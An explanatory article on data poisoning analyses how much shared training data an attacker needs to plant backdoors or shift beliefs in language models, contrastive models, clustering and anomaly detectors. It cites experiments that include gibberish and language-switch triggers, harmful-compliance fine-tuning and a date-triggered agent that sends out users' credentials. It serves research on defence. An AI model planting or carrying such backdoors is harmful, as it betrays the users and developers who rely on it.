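# How much of a shared data pool must an attacker control to poison a model that learns without labels?

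## What does it mean to control a learner through data that others also write?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data to alter what a machine-learning model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. Developers of large language models and image models now train on text and pictures from the public web. This is far more data than any staff could read, and anyone who can edit a wiki, post a comment or run a website can write to some part of it.

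Most shared training data has no human labels. An unsupervised learner is a model that trains on unlabelled data. The term here includes self-supervised models, which learn by predicting hidden or next parts of their own input. Published estimates of how much data an attacker needs to control differ by several orders of magnitude. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "control" to mean quite different powers and count different results as success.

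### Where the training signal comes from

A supervised image classifier learns from examples that people have labeled, such as a photograph paired with the word "dog", while an unsupervised learner takes its targets from the data. Large language models do this through next-token prediction, in which the model guesses each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. After "The capital of France is", the right answer is whatever comes next in the document. Contrastive learning trains a model to give related items similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that work like coordinates, and unrelated items dissimilar ones. Two crops of one photograph should have similar embeddings, and so should a photograph and its caption in models that handle both pictures and text.

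Clustering groups similar items, as when a security firm sorts unknown malware into families. Anomaly detection learns what ordinary data look like and flags data that differ. The detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), for example, computes the centre of a sample of harmless network traffic and raises an alarm at anything farther than a set distance from it.

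The absence of labels changes the attacker's task. In supervised learning, some attackers can submit examples but can't control their labels, and NIST notes that backdoor attacks under this restriction typically need more poisoned samples. Someone who writes web text doesn't have this restriction, because the text supplies both the input and the output the model learns to predict. The advantage is less clear in image models. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that an attacker on a supervised classifier can mislabel a picture, whereas an attacker on a contrastive model can only try to move the picture's embedding and hope that a later classifier misclassifies it. The model may also reconcile a false caption with its picture by moving the caption's embedding instead.

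Attackers can also target clustering models. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) argue that a visual mark which survives random cropping and recolouring appears in both views of the same image. The training objective rewards features the two views share, so the model learns to treat the mark as meaningful without being told which group the image belongs to.

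The lack of labels hurts the defender more than the attacker. A reviewer can catch a picture of a cat labelled "dog", but a web page that calls one make of car more comfortable than another isn't obviously wrong, and the dataset contains no correct answer to check it against. Many defences against poisoned classifiers look for examples whose label and content disagree, or for a class that inputs can be moved into with suspiciously small changes. Neither check carries over directly to data without labels. People could in principle review the data, but *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), which studies models that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, argues that reviewing the unlabelled data by hand would remove the economic reason for collecting them.

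### Shared pools, owned datasets and breached databases

A shared data environment is a pool of training data that many parties can write to and no single party fully checks. Examples include web crawls, wikis, lists of image links and network traffic. As one of many writers, the attacker can add material, and on a wiki can change other people's material until somebody reverts the edit, but cannot rewrite the pool at will.

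Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, distinguish an attacker who can only add examples from one who changes the existing training set. They consider the second less realistic because the attacker would have to breach the defender's database. An attacker with that access can alter every record, while one who only adds examples can never bring the poisoned portion to 100%. A dataset's owner can also alter every record, and according to *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), the "attacker" in this line of work is usually an owner who wants to share data while stopping others from extracting sensitive information. Attacks that depend on altering most of a dataset are therefore little evidence of what an outsider could do by adding data through the web.

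Some attackers control the training process as well as the data. *DEFUSE* (2026), a proposed defence for self-supervised image models, distinguishes attackers who slip data into an unlabelled pool from those who run the whole of pretraining and hand over a finished model. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) claim that all existing backdoor attacks on generative models need some control over training. That holds for the image generators they review, but not for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models using only poisoned documents.

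Poisoned training data changes the model itself, while text that a deployed model retrieves at run time affects only the answers for which the model reads it. NIST therefore lists control over such text as a separate capability.

### Three goals

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, the model wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. For a backdoor to work, someone must also put the trigger into the model's input after deployment. This may be the attacker, or ordinary users if the trigger is a phrase they type anyway.

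A belief shift is a change in a model's output about an ordinary subject, with no trigger needed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested for one by mixing in short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and checking which of the two the model then preferred in sentences it had not seen. Mohus and colleagues' attack on image generators is related. It changes how often two features occur together in the output without changing how often each one occurs. Targeted poisoning is also related, and makes a model misread one particular picture with no trigger added to it.

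General degradation is a loss of quality on ordinary inputs. NIST classifies attacks that cause it as availability attacks, because the attacker aims to make the model useless.

Published papers do not always follow these definitions. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack is a backdoor, because the model works normally without the trigger, but they call it "denial-of-service", which sounds like degradation. Graf and colleagues classify producing nonsense in response to certain phrases as degrading model quality. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces part of the confusion to vocabulary that researchers took from work on classifiers, where a wrong answer is just a wrong class.

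The meaning of a reported number also depends on the attacker's goal. For backdoors, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A clean model should score close to zero on, say, switching from English to German after a meaningless trigger. On the company comparisons, Graf and colleagues found that clean base models already preferred the attacker's choice 52% to 55% of the time. A score of 60% would indicate a serious backdoor but only a slight belief shift, so they report the difference from a clean model of the same size.

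### The parts of control

An attacker's control depends on how many examples they get into the training set and what share of the set those examples make up. It also depends on which fields they can write. An image-caption pair has two fields, while a web page has a main text, perhaps a comment section, and advertising space. A commenter can add forty words below an article but cannot edit the article itself.

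Timing matters because the attacker's material must be in the pool when someone collects it, and because training has stages. Pretraining on web text comes first. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, then turns the pretrained model into a product. An attacker on the web mostly reaches pretraining. Data for the later stages often come from contractors, whom Souly and colleagues consider a possible route for poisoning, though they note that its feasibility is less well studied.

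Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the data, the model and its settings. In a black-box attack, they know almost nothing, and "gray-box" covers everything in between. White-box results are useful as a worst case but are a poor guide to what a typical outsider could achieve.

The last part is duration. One burst of writing may be enough to poison a model trained once. A model that keeps learning from fresh data gives the attacker repeated chances, but may also require repeated effort. NIST gives the example of detectors that guard industrial plants, which operators retrain on live readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept a later attack.

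Researchers combine these parts in very different ways. For instance, *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) assumes an attacker who has a large share of the images but cannot see the model.

| Work | What the attacker writes | How much | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | New image-caption pairs | 1 to 512 pairs for one target image; 150 to 1,500 for a backdoor | Captions from the training set, but not the data for the later task |
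| *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* | New images | At most 0.5% of the set | A small set of images of the target class, but not the model or its settings |
| Zhou and colleagues | Marked versions of existing images | A small fraction of the set | Either the full model, or only a stand-in built on similar data |
| Mohus and colleagues | Changes to a dataset before the victim gets it | A subset of the data | The dataset, but not the model or its training |
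| Graf and colleagues | Comments on other people's web pages | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens in the training runs | Public filtering tools, but not which pages the crawler will take |
| Souly and colleagues | Whole documents | 100, 250 or 500 documents in the main runs | Not varied |

The attackers in the last two rows both target language models, but a figure obtained for one does not apply to the other without further assumptions, because an attacker who can write a whole document has more power than one who can only comment on it.

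### Counts and shares

Some notation makes the comparison easier. Let k be the poison count, the number of attacker-written examples in the final training set, and N the number of clean examples. The poison share is then

ε = k / (N + k).

The amount of competing clean data, m, is the number of clean examples that bear on the same trigger or subject as the poison. Even if N is the same, m may be zero for a meaningless string of characters and in the millions for a famous company. The inclusion probability, p, is the chance that an attempted insertion ends up in the final training set. An attacker who wants k examples in the set needs about k/p attempts.

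The 250 poisoned documents with which Souly and colleagues backdoored models of several sizes show how a count turns into a share. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, so together they came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, had a standard training corpus of 12 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.0035%. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, had 260 billion tokens, and there the same documents made up 0.00016%. (Strictly, the poison belongs in the denominator as well, but at this scale it changes nothing.)

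A share can also be converted to a count. The 0.1% share that earlier work on pretraining had assumed comes to 260 million tokens in the larger corpus, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker who needs a fixed share must therefore supply more text each time the corpus grows, while one who needs a fixed number of documents has no extra work and may even benefit, because the larger corpus may draw on more places where the attacker can write.

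An attacker's share also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. Graf and colleagues estimate p at about 0.13% for comments on pages in a large public web crawl, and observe that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of one modern training corpus. That comparison is correct for documents, but their inserted comments averaged under 40 words, each on a page with text of its own, so the attacker's share of tokens would be much smaller than the comparison implies. The definition of an attempt matters just as much. Their p covers every page in the sample, including the large majority with no comment section. At that rate, 250 poisoned pages would take about 190,000 attempts, but someone who tried only pages that accept comments would need far fewer.

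Finally, researchers use different denominators. Lu and colleagues state the attacker's budget as a fraction of the clean data alone, k/N, so an attacker who doubles the size of the dataset has a budget of 100%, compared with 50% under the formula above. Zhou and colleagues replace clean images instead of adding new ones, which leaves the total unchanged. The choice of denominator matters for attacks that need a tenth of the data or more, but hardly matters below about 1%.

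### Six conditions

Data that an attacker writes will change a model in use only if all of the following hold.

1. The attacker can write to the pool.
2. The developer, or whoever supplies the developer, collects what the attacker wrote. Advertisements on web pages mostly fail here, because their text does not reach the plain text that crawlers extract.
3. The material survives filtering, which includes the removal of duplicates, foreign-language pages and low-quality text.
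4. The model learns the intended behaviour from it.
5. The behaviour outlasts later training.
6. Nobody notices in time, whether in the data, in tests of the model or in its use.

Writing, collection and filtering determine p. Graf and colleagues express it as the product P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered). Each factor is the chance that material passes one stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. A single factor near zero stops the attack, however easy the other steps are.

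Few experiments follow one piece of poison through the whole sequence. Souly and colleagues start at the fourth condition, with the poisoned documents already in the training set. Graf and colleagues use simulation to estimate the first three conditions, and separately train models on controlled amounts of poison. A success in any of these experiments does not show that the poison would meet the conditions that the experiment left out.

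Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. More poison generally makes the model more likely to learn from it, but NIST notes that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data. The sixth condition is hardest to meet for attacks meant to degrade the model's general performance, because the damage shows up in figures that developers routinely monitor.

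## When must the attacker control a share of the data?

An attacker needs a share of the data, not just a fixed number of examples, when the learner's output is an average over everything it trained on. Suppose a system estimates the typical value of some quantity from 1,000,000 clean readings that average 0, and a filter rejects any reading above 10. An attacker who wants to move the average to 1 does best by submitting readings of exactly 10. With k of them, the new average is

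10k / (1,000,000 + k),

which equals 1 when k is about 111,000, a poison share of 10%. With 2,000,000 clean readings the attacker needs about 222,000, and the share is still 10%.

More generally, the average moves by ε × B, where B is the greatest distance from the clean average that the filter allows. Without the filter, a single reading of 1,000,001 would move the average to 1. So an attacker needs to control a share of the data only if something limits the influence of each example.

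Statisticians often describe poisoned data with a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The data come from a mixture

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of the clean data and Q is any distribution the attacker likes. Each example comes from Q with probability ε. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε) times the mean of P plus ε times the mean of Q, so for a given Q the shift is proportional to ε. Huber's model fixes the attacker's share and leaves the content of the poison open, which makes it useful for worst-case results. It doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which clean examples to delete.

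The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from its clean value. For the mean, this is practically zero, because one extreme reading is enough. For the median, it is 50%, because the middle value stays within the range of the clean readings while they are the majority. If the attacker in the example adds 111,000 readings above all the clean ones, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the clean readings to about the 56th. If the clean readings follow a bell curve, this shifts the median by 0.14 standard deviations, however large the attacker's readings are.

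Using the median makes a given share of the data less useful to the attacker, but if the clean data double, the attacker still needs twice as many readings to cause the same shift. The median resists poisoning only when many clean readings lie near the middle. If half the clean readings lie near −5 and half near 5, a few extra readings can move the median from one group to the other.

### A detector that keeps learning

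The filter in the example was fixed. Detectors that update themselves move their filter along with the data, so poison they accept changes what they accept later. Kloft and Laskov, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can exploit this. In the detector they analysed, each point that falls within a fixed radius of the centre moves the centre towards it by 1/w of the distance between them, where w is the number of points in the detector's window.

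The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that currently lies outside the radius. Points beyond the boundary have no effect because the detector rejects them, so the most effective poison lies on the boundary, in the direction of the malicious request. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic and D the distance the centre has moved from its clean position, measured in radii. Attack points lie one radius ahead of the centre and on average push it forward by ν/w per arriving point. Clean points lie on average a distance D behind the centre and pull it back by (1 − ν)D/w. The expected movement per point is therefore

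[ν − (1 − ν)D] / w,

which falls to zero when

D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, and one with 50% can move it by at most a full radius. Continuing the attack for longer doesn't raise these limits, and the window size affects only how quickly the centre approaches them. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation of an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a window of 100,000 points, the centre closely followed the predicted path over 500,000 updates. The predicted shift after that many updates is 99% of the limit.

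This result assumes that each update has a fixed weight, that the average of clean traffic stays at the original centre, and that the attacker always knows the detector's exact state, which is generous to the attacker. The least realistic assumption is that the detector keeps accepting all clean traffic even after its centre has moved, which Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". A real detector would start to reject clean points on the side it had moved away from. Those points would no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker would move it faster.

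Their second model drops this assumption and adds a safeguard. If the rate of false alarms goes above a limit α, the operator restores a safe version of the detector and switches off learning for a while. The average displacement then cannot exceed

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 from the simple formula. The simple formula is therefore a good approximation as long as somebody monitors false alarms.

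If nothing limits the attacker's share of the traffic, the ceiling disappears, and the number of attack points needed depends on whether the detector discards old points. A detector that keeps every point gives each new one less weight than the last. To move it by D radii, the attacker needs at least w(e^D − 1) points, where w is the number of points it started with. If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of w points, the attacker needs only about wD. With w = 1,000, a shift of five radii would take about 147,000 attack points against the first detector and 5,000 against the second. Keeping every point is safer, but it makes the detector slow to adapt as ordinary traffic changes. Kloft and Laskov also tried different rules for choosing which old point to discard, and none of them restored the protection that comes from keeping every point.

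They tested the theory on 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 classes of exploit altered to resemble ordinary requests. With no limit on the attacker's traffic, the number of points the attacker had to replace was at most 35% of the number the detector started with. With a limit, the share of traffic needed depended on how far the exploit lay outside the boundary, rising from 5.5% at 0.058 radii to 15.2% at 0.179 radii. In simulations of one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, an attacker with 16% of the traffic succeeded and one with 14% failed.

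These shares are low because the exploits were already close to the boundary. An exploit a full radius outside it would require the attacker to control half of all traffic. The work needed to reach a given share also depends on how busy the site is. A share of 5.5% takes 58 requests on a website with 1,000 clean requests a day, and about 580,000 on one with ten million. Kloft and Laskov expect the required volume to be prohibitive on highly visible sites, though they don't consider a limit on traffic sufficient protection by itself.

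### Gradual poisoning of network monitors

More complicated detectors can also depend on averages. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. A network operator can apply it to traffic volumes on many links at once, treat the main directions of variation as normal, and investigate any traffic that doesn't fit them. Variance is an average of squared deviations, so a few large deviations count for more than they would in an ordinary mean. An attacker who adds irregular traffic along one route increases the variance there, and the detector may then treat large swings on that route as normal.

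*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates ways of poisoning such a detector and develops a defence. In its experiments, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data. The miss rate doubled when the attacker added an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the chosen route, and reached 24% when the attacker added 10%. The traffic percentages measure extra volume on particular links, not a share of training examples, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for the centroid detector.

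The group also tested a slower attack that spread the poisoning over several weeks of retraining. Raising the volume by 5% each week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. This resembles the moving centroid, because the detector is retrained each week with the previous week's slightly inflated traffic as its baseline, which leaves room for a further increase. The ANTIDOTE defence replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians, so extreme readings have less influence on what the detector learns.

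### Joining clusters with a few points

Some learners, such as single-linkage clustering, don't average. Single-linkage clustering starts with every data point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) explains that the method defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their nearest members. The analyst chooses a cutoff distance at which merging stops, because otherwise all the points would end up in one cluster.

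Suppose two families of malware are 10 units apart at their nearest points and the cutoff is 4. If the attacker adds two points spaced evenly across the gap, each step is about 3.3 units, so the families merge. The attacker needs two points whether each family has a hundred members or a hundred million. More clean data could make the attack easier, because new members at the edges of the families may narrow the gap.

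In experiments on real-world data, Biggio and colleagues found that single-linkage clustering can be highly vulnerable to an attacker who controls a very small fraction of the input (*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, 2018). They attribute this partly to how the method measures the distance between two clusters, which is by their closest points. If it measured the distance between cluster centres instead, the attacker would have to move an average and would again need to control a share of the data.

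An attacker can also find a good place to attack without a large search. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, the attacker considers one candidate point for each of the shortest links between existing clusters, so a dataset with 20 clusters has 19 candidates however many samples it contains. In practice, the attacker must also produce real programs whose measured behaviour falls in the gap between clusters, which is harder than choosing a point.

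### Loss of quality in language models

Language models are trained to minimise the average loss over all their training tokens, so how much poisoning degrades a model overall should depend on the poison's share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, tested this on models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted poisoned sequences at random places in a corpus of web text. These sequences contained a trigger followed by either random characters or French text. They then compared each resulting model with a clean one of the same design and training length.

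They measured quality by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the text that actually comes next. The damage is

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

with both perplexities measured on clean text. Across the shares they tested, the damage approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cε^a.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the attacker's share shrinks. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a is 2, 100 when a is 1, and only 10 when a is 0.5.

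Smooth theory predicts an exponent of 2. Imagine a model with one parameter and a clean loss shaped like a bowl, with training ending at the bottom. A small poison share tilts the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point by a distance proportional to ε, say εs. The bottom of a bowl is flat, so moving away from it costs little at first. The clean loss rises by about

½Hε²s²,

where H is the curvature of the bowl. Halder and colleagues prove that the same rule generally holds with many parameters, provided the loss is smooth in a precise sense and the clean model has reached a proper minimum of both its training loss and the loss used to evaluate it.

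The trained models didn't follow this rule. In the smaller models, the fitted exponent was about 1 early in training and then fell towards 0, so the damage depended less and less on the exact share. In the larger models, it started near 1 and rose above 1. The constant C also changed during training. A developer therefore can't use an exponent measured on one model to predict the damage to another.

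Halder and colleagues propose heavy-tailed data as an explanation. In such data, rare examples have very large values and carry much of the useful information. They studied a simple regression model that clips the influence of each example at a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence on the result. The best threshold depends on the share of poisoned data, and this dependence produces fractional exponents.

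The exponent also depends on how much data there is for each parameter. Suppose the probability that a value exceeds t falls as t^(−q). With ample data, the exponent is

2 − 2/q,

but if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, it is

q / (q + 2).

For q = 2 these formulas give 1 and 0.5, and simulations agreed with both. The difference comes from dilution. When many clean examples bear on each parameter, the poison shifts every parameter by a small amount, about ετ, and contributes about (ετ)² to the error. When only a few clean examples bear on a parameter, one poisoned example can outweigh them, even in a model that averages its data, and cause an error of about τ² on that parameter. The share ε then determines how many parameters the poison affects, so the total error is about ετ².

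These exponents are exact for the regression model, but it is a modelling hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in language models. Halder and colleagues approximate the loss late in training by a quadratic bowl with many directions, some steep and some nearly flat. Training progresses slowly along the nearly flat directions, so stopping after a finite time has an effect similar to clipping. If there are enough of these directions, the theory gives a fractional exponent.

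There is some evidence for this last condition. In a model with 168 million parameters, the proportion of directions with curvature below x was estimated to shrink roughly as x^0.33 near zero. Combined with the neutral values suggested for the theory's other quantities, this gives a ≈ 1.14. That fits the rise above 1 in the larger models, but the support is weak because the other values are assumptions.

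The authors also warn that the law may change at very small poison shares. They deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do, so their curves can't show what happens to general quality at shares as small as those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The authors don't measure whether the trigger works.

### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much protection a defender can gain by choosing a learner that is less sensitive to poison. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. According to the conjecture, no defence can guarantee accuracy on that input if the attacker can alter more than about N/n examples in a training set of size N. Formally, the limit is Θ(N/n), meaning it is proportional to N/n with an unspecified constant.

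Intuitively, a learner needs at least n good examples. If 1/n of the pool is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so the sample can't be relied on to be clean. With n = 1,000 and a pool of N = 1,000,000 examples, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples.

The limit applies to each input separately. For example, in a set of handwritten digits, a 1 is usually easy to learn and a 6 or an 8 is harder, so the harder digits should be easier to attack. Wang and colleagues prove the rule for several simplified problems. In one of them, the learner has to memorise an unrelated label for every possible input. If there are 10,000 equally common inputs, each appears in about 0.01% of the training examples. The attacker has to counter only the examples of the targeted input, so altering a share of that order defeats any learner. The number of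 examples the attacker must alter here depends on how many clean examples bear on the target, not on the size of the whole dataset.

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that comes close to the proposed limit, divides the training set into parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With a million examples and a learner that needs 1,000, the defender can train 1,000 models. Each added example affects only one of them, so if nearly all the models are right to begin with, an attacker needs about 500 examples to overturn the vote. If the conjecture is true, other defences can improve on this by more than a constant factor only by finding a learner that needs fewer clean examples. To improve the learner, Wang and colleagues changed how it creates altered copies of its training pictures. This doubled the guaranteed protection on a standard set of small photographs and tripled it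 on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

If the conjecture holds, doubling N while n stays the same doubles the number of poisoned examples the best defence can tolerate, but the share it can tolerate is still about 1/n. A larger clean dataset therefore helps against an attacker who can add only a fixed number of examples, but not against one whose contribution grows in proportion to the pool, such as someone who controls a constant fraction of the websites in a crawl.

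The theory concerns labelled classification, and nobody has shown that the same limit holds for models that learn without labels. It also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as add them, which is more power than someone who writes to the web usually has. The conjecture describes the best possible defence, and an ordinary model trained on the whole pool may fail with far less poison. The conjecture is therefore compatible with experiments in which a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

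## When is a small, fixed number of examples enough?

For some backdoors, a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, and the number needed barely changes when the amount of clean data grows twentyfold. The main evidence comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, who trained 72 language models from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The eight combinations of model and dataset had 6 to 260 billion tokens of training text. For each combination, the researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and repeated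 every run with three random seeds.

A poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a stretch of random tokens. To measure whether the model had learned to write gibberish after the trigger, the group let each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ log p_t ],

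where p_t is the probability of the t-th token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so gibberish scores far higher than prose. The group counted an average increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was noticeably degraded by then. This is a rule of thumb, and an average can't show what fraction of the prompts produced gibberish.

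### The same count at every size

The attack worked with 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every model size and amount of clean data tested. Perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training, well above the threshold. The attack didn't work with 100 documents.

These results rule out the possibility that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. A hundred documents were too few even for the model trained on 6 billion tokens, so at a fixed share the model trained on 260 billion tokens would have required more than 4,300, yet 250 were enough. The evidence that the required number is exactly constant is weaker. The group tested only three counts, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could more than double from one model to another without changing the outcomes.

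The poison was spread evenly through training, so at the halfway point all the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, though the largest had read over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. The backdoor still appeared at a similar stage in all of them. The match was closest with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges for the different models overlapped throughout training.

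Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in these runs, which makes the result harder to interpret. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and this could have offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean data. The runs on half and double the usual amount of data separate the two effects because they keep the model size fixed. They also showed no clear dependence on the amount of clean data, but they cover only a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be easier to poison, and that more clean data may make poisoning slightly harder.

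### How the poison is packed into batches

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions from throughout training. The group resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned data added, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Switching languages leaves the output coherent, unlike the gibberish in the first experiments, so this tested whether the first result depended on the behaviour being so crude.

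The group would have preferred to test a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. But a pretrained model continues harmful text even without a backdoor, so the backdoor's effect can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse.

Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, attacks had similar success rates on models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. Models with lower poisoning rates had trained on more clean text by that point. The group then varied how the poison was distributed over batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each update of its parameters. Poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in them were poisoned. The spacing between poisoned batches made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they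 made up a larger share of each poisoned batch.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences, so 1,024 poisoned sequences are spread over two batches if half of each batch is poisoned, and over ten if a tenth is. The model gets five times as many updates on poisoned data in the second case. They present this as a hypothesis for further study and expect the effect not to matter in real attacks, where poisoned documents would rarely share a batch.

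Another test on Pythia inserted batches made up entirely of poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps. With the size of the updates held equal, four such batches produced a strong backdoor at all three points, so the amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no visible difference. But four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, many times more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the behaviours differ, but they fit the finding that tightly packed poison is less efficient. The number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant across dataset sizes and still vary a great deal with how the poison is arranged.

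The poison had little effect on ordinary performance, with a backdoored Pythia model scoring within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, but this largely disappeared with further clean training. A backdoor planted early is therefore harder to find by trying similar phrases.

Further clean training also weakened the backdoor, though slowly. Three arrangements of the poison produced backdoors with nearly perfect success at first, but these faded at different speeds, and the group found no rule that explained the differences. A simulated alignment stage, which trained the model to answer German questions in English, cut the success rate on Pythia almost to zero. This test favoured the defender because the training directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer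 who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it this way.

### Fine-tuning with tens of examples

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they were followed by a trigger. Each dataset contained harmless instructions, poisoned examples, and examples of the model refusing harmful requests without the trigger. There were as many refusals as poisoned examples. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the group increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

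They repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, through the company's public fine-tuning service, and added a version in which the trigger made the model answer in German. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

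The group also searched automatically for simple formulas that fitted the results. For the German backdoor they found

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the poison count. The success rate does fall as n grows, but adding a few more poisoned examples makes up for it. Under this formula, holding the success rate at 80% while n rises from 1,000 to 100,000 requires only about 17% more poison. A proportional rule would require 100 times more. For Pythia, the best formula didn't contain the size of the dataset at all. The group cautions that many other formulas would fit about as well, so these shouldn't be used to extrapolate to much larger datasets.

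Other training choices had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. When the group lowered it by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. An attacker who can't see the developer's settings therefore can't know exactly how many examples are needed, even if dataset size doesn't matter.

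The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was mixed evenly through the fine-tuning data. When all of it came at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not. The amount of clean data made a difference in this case, because the attacker needed more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. The group has no good explanation, but suggests that the clean training somehow moves the model to a state where the backdoor is harder to learn. When the poison came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

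### A behaviour that takes 750 examples or more

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data, using a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date given to the model fell in 2026, it was meant to issue the command the user needed and add another that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. In this scenario, the attacker trains and publishes the model, and so controls all the data.

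The team ran 161 fine-tuning experiments, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. A run counted as successful if the model issued the malicious command on at least 90% of test requests that contained the trigger. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Runs with 750 poisoned and 795 benign examples also failed, although 49% of their data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

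Sorting the runs by poison share gives a less orderly picture:

| Poison share of the fine-tuning data | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
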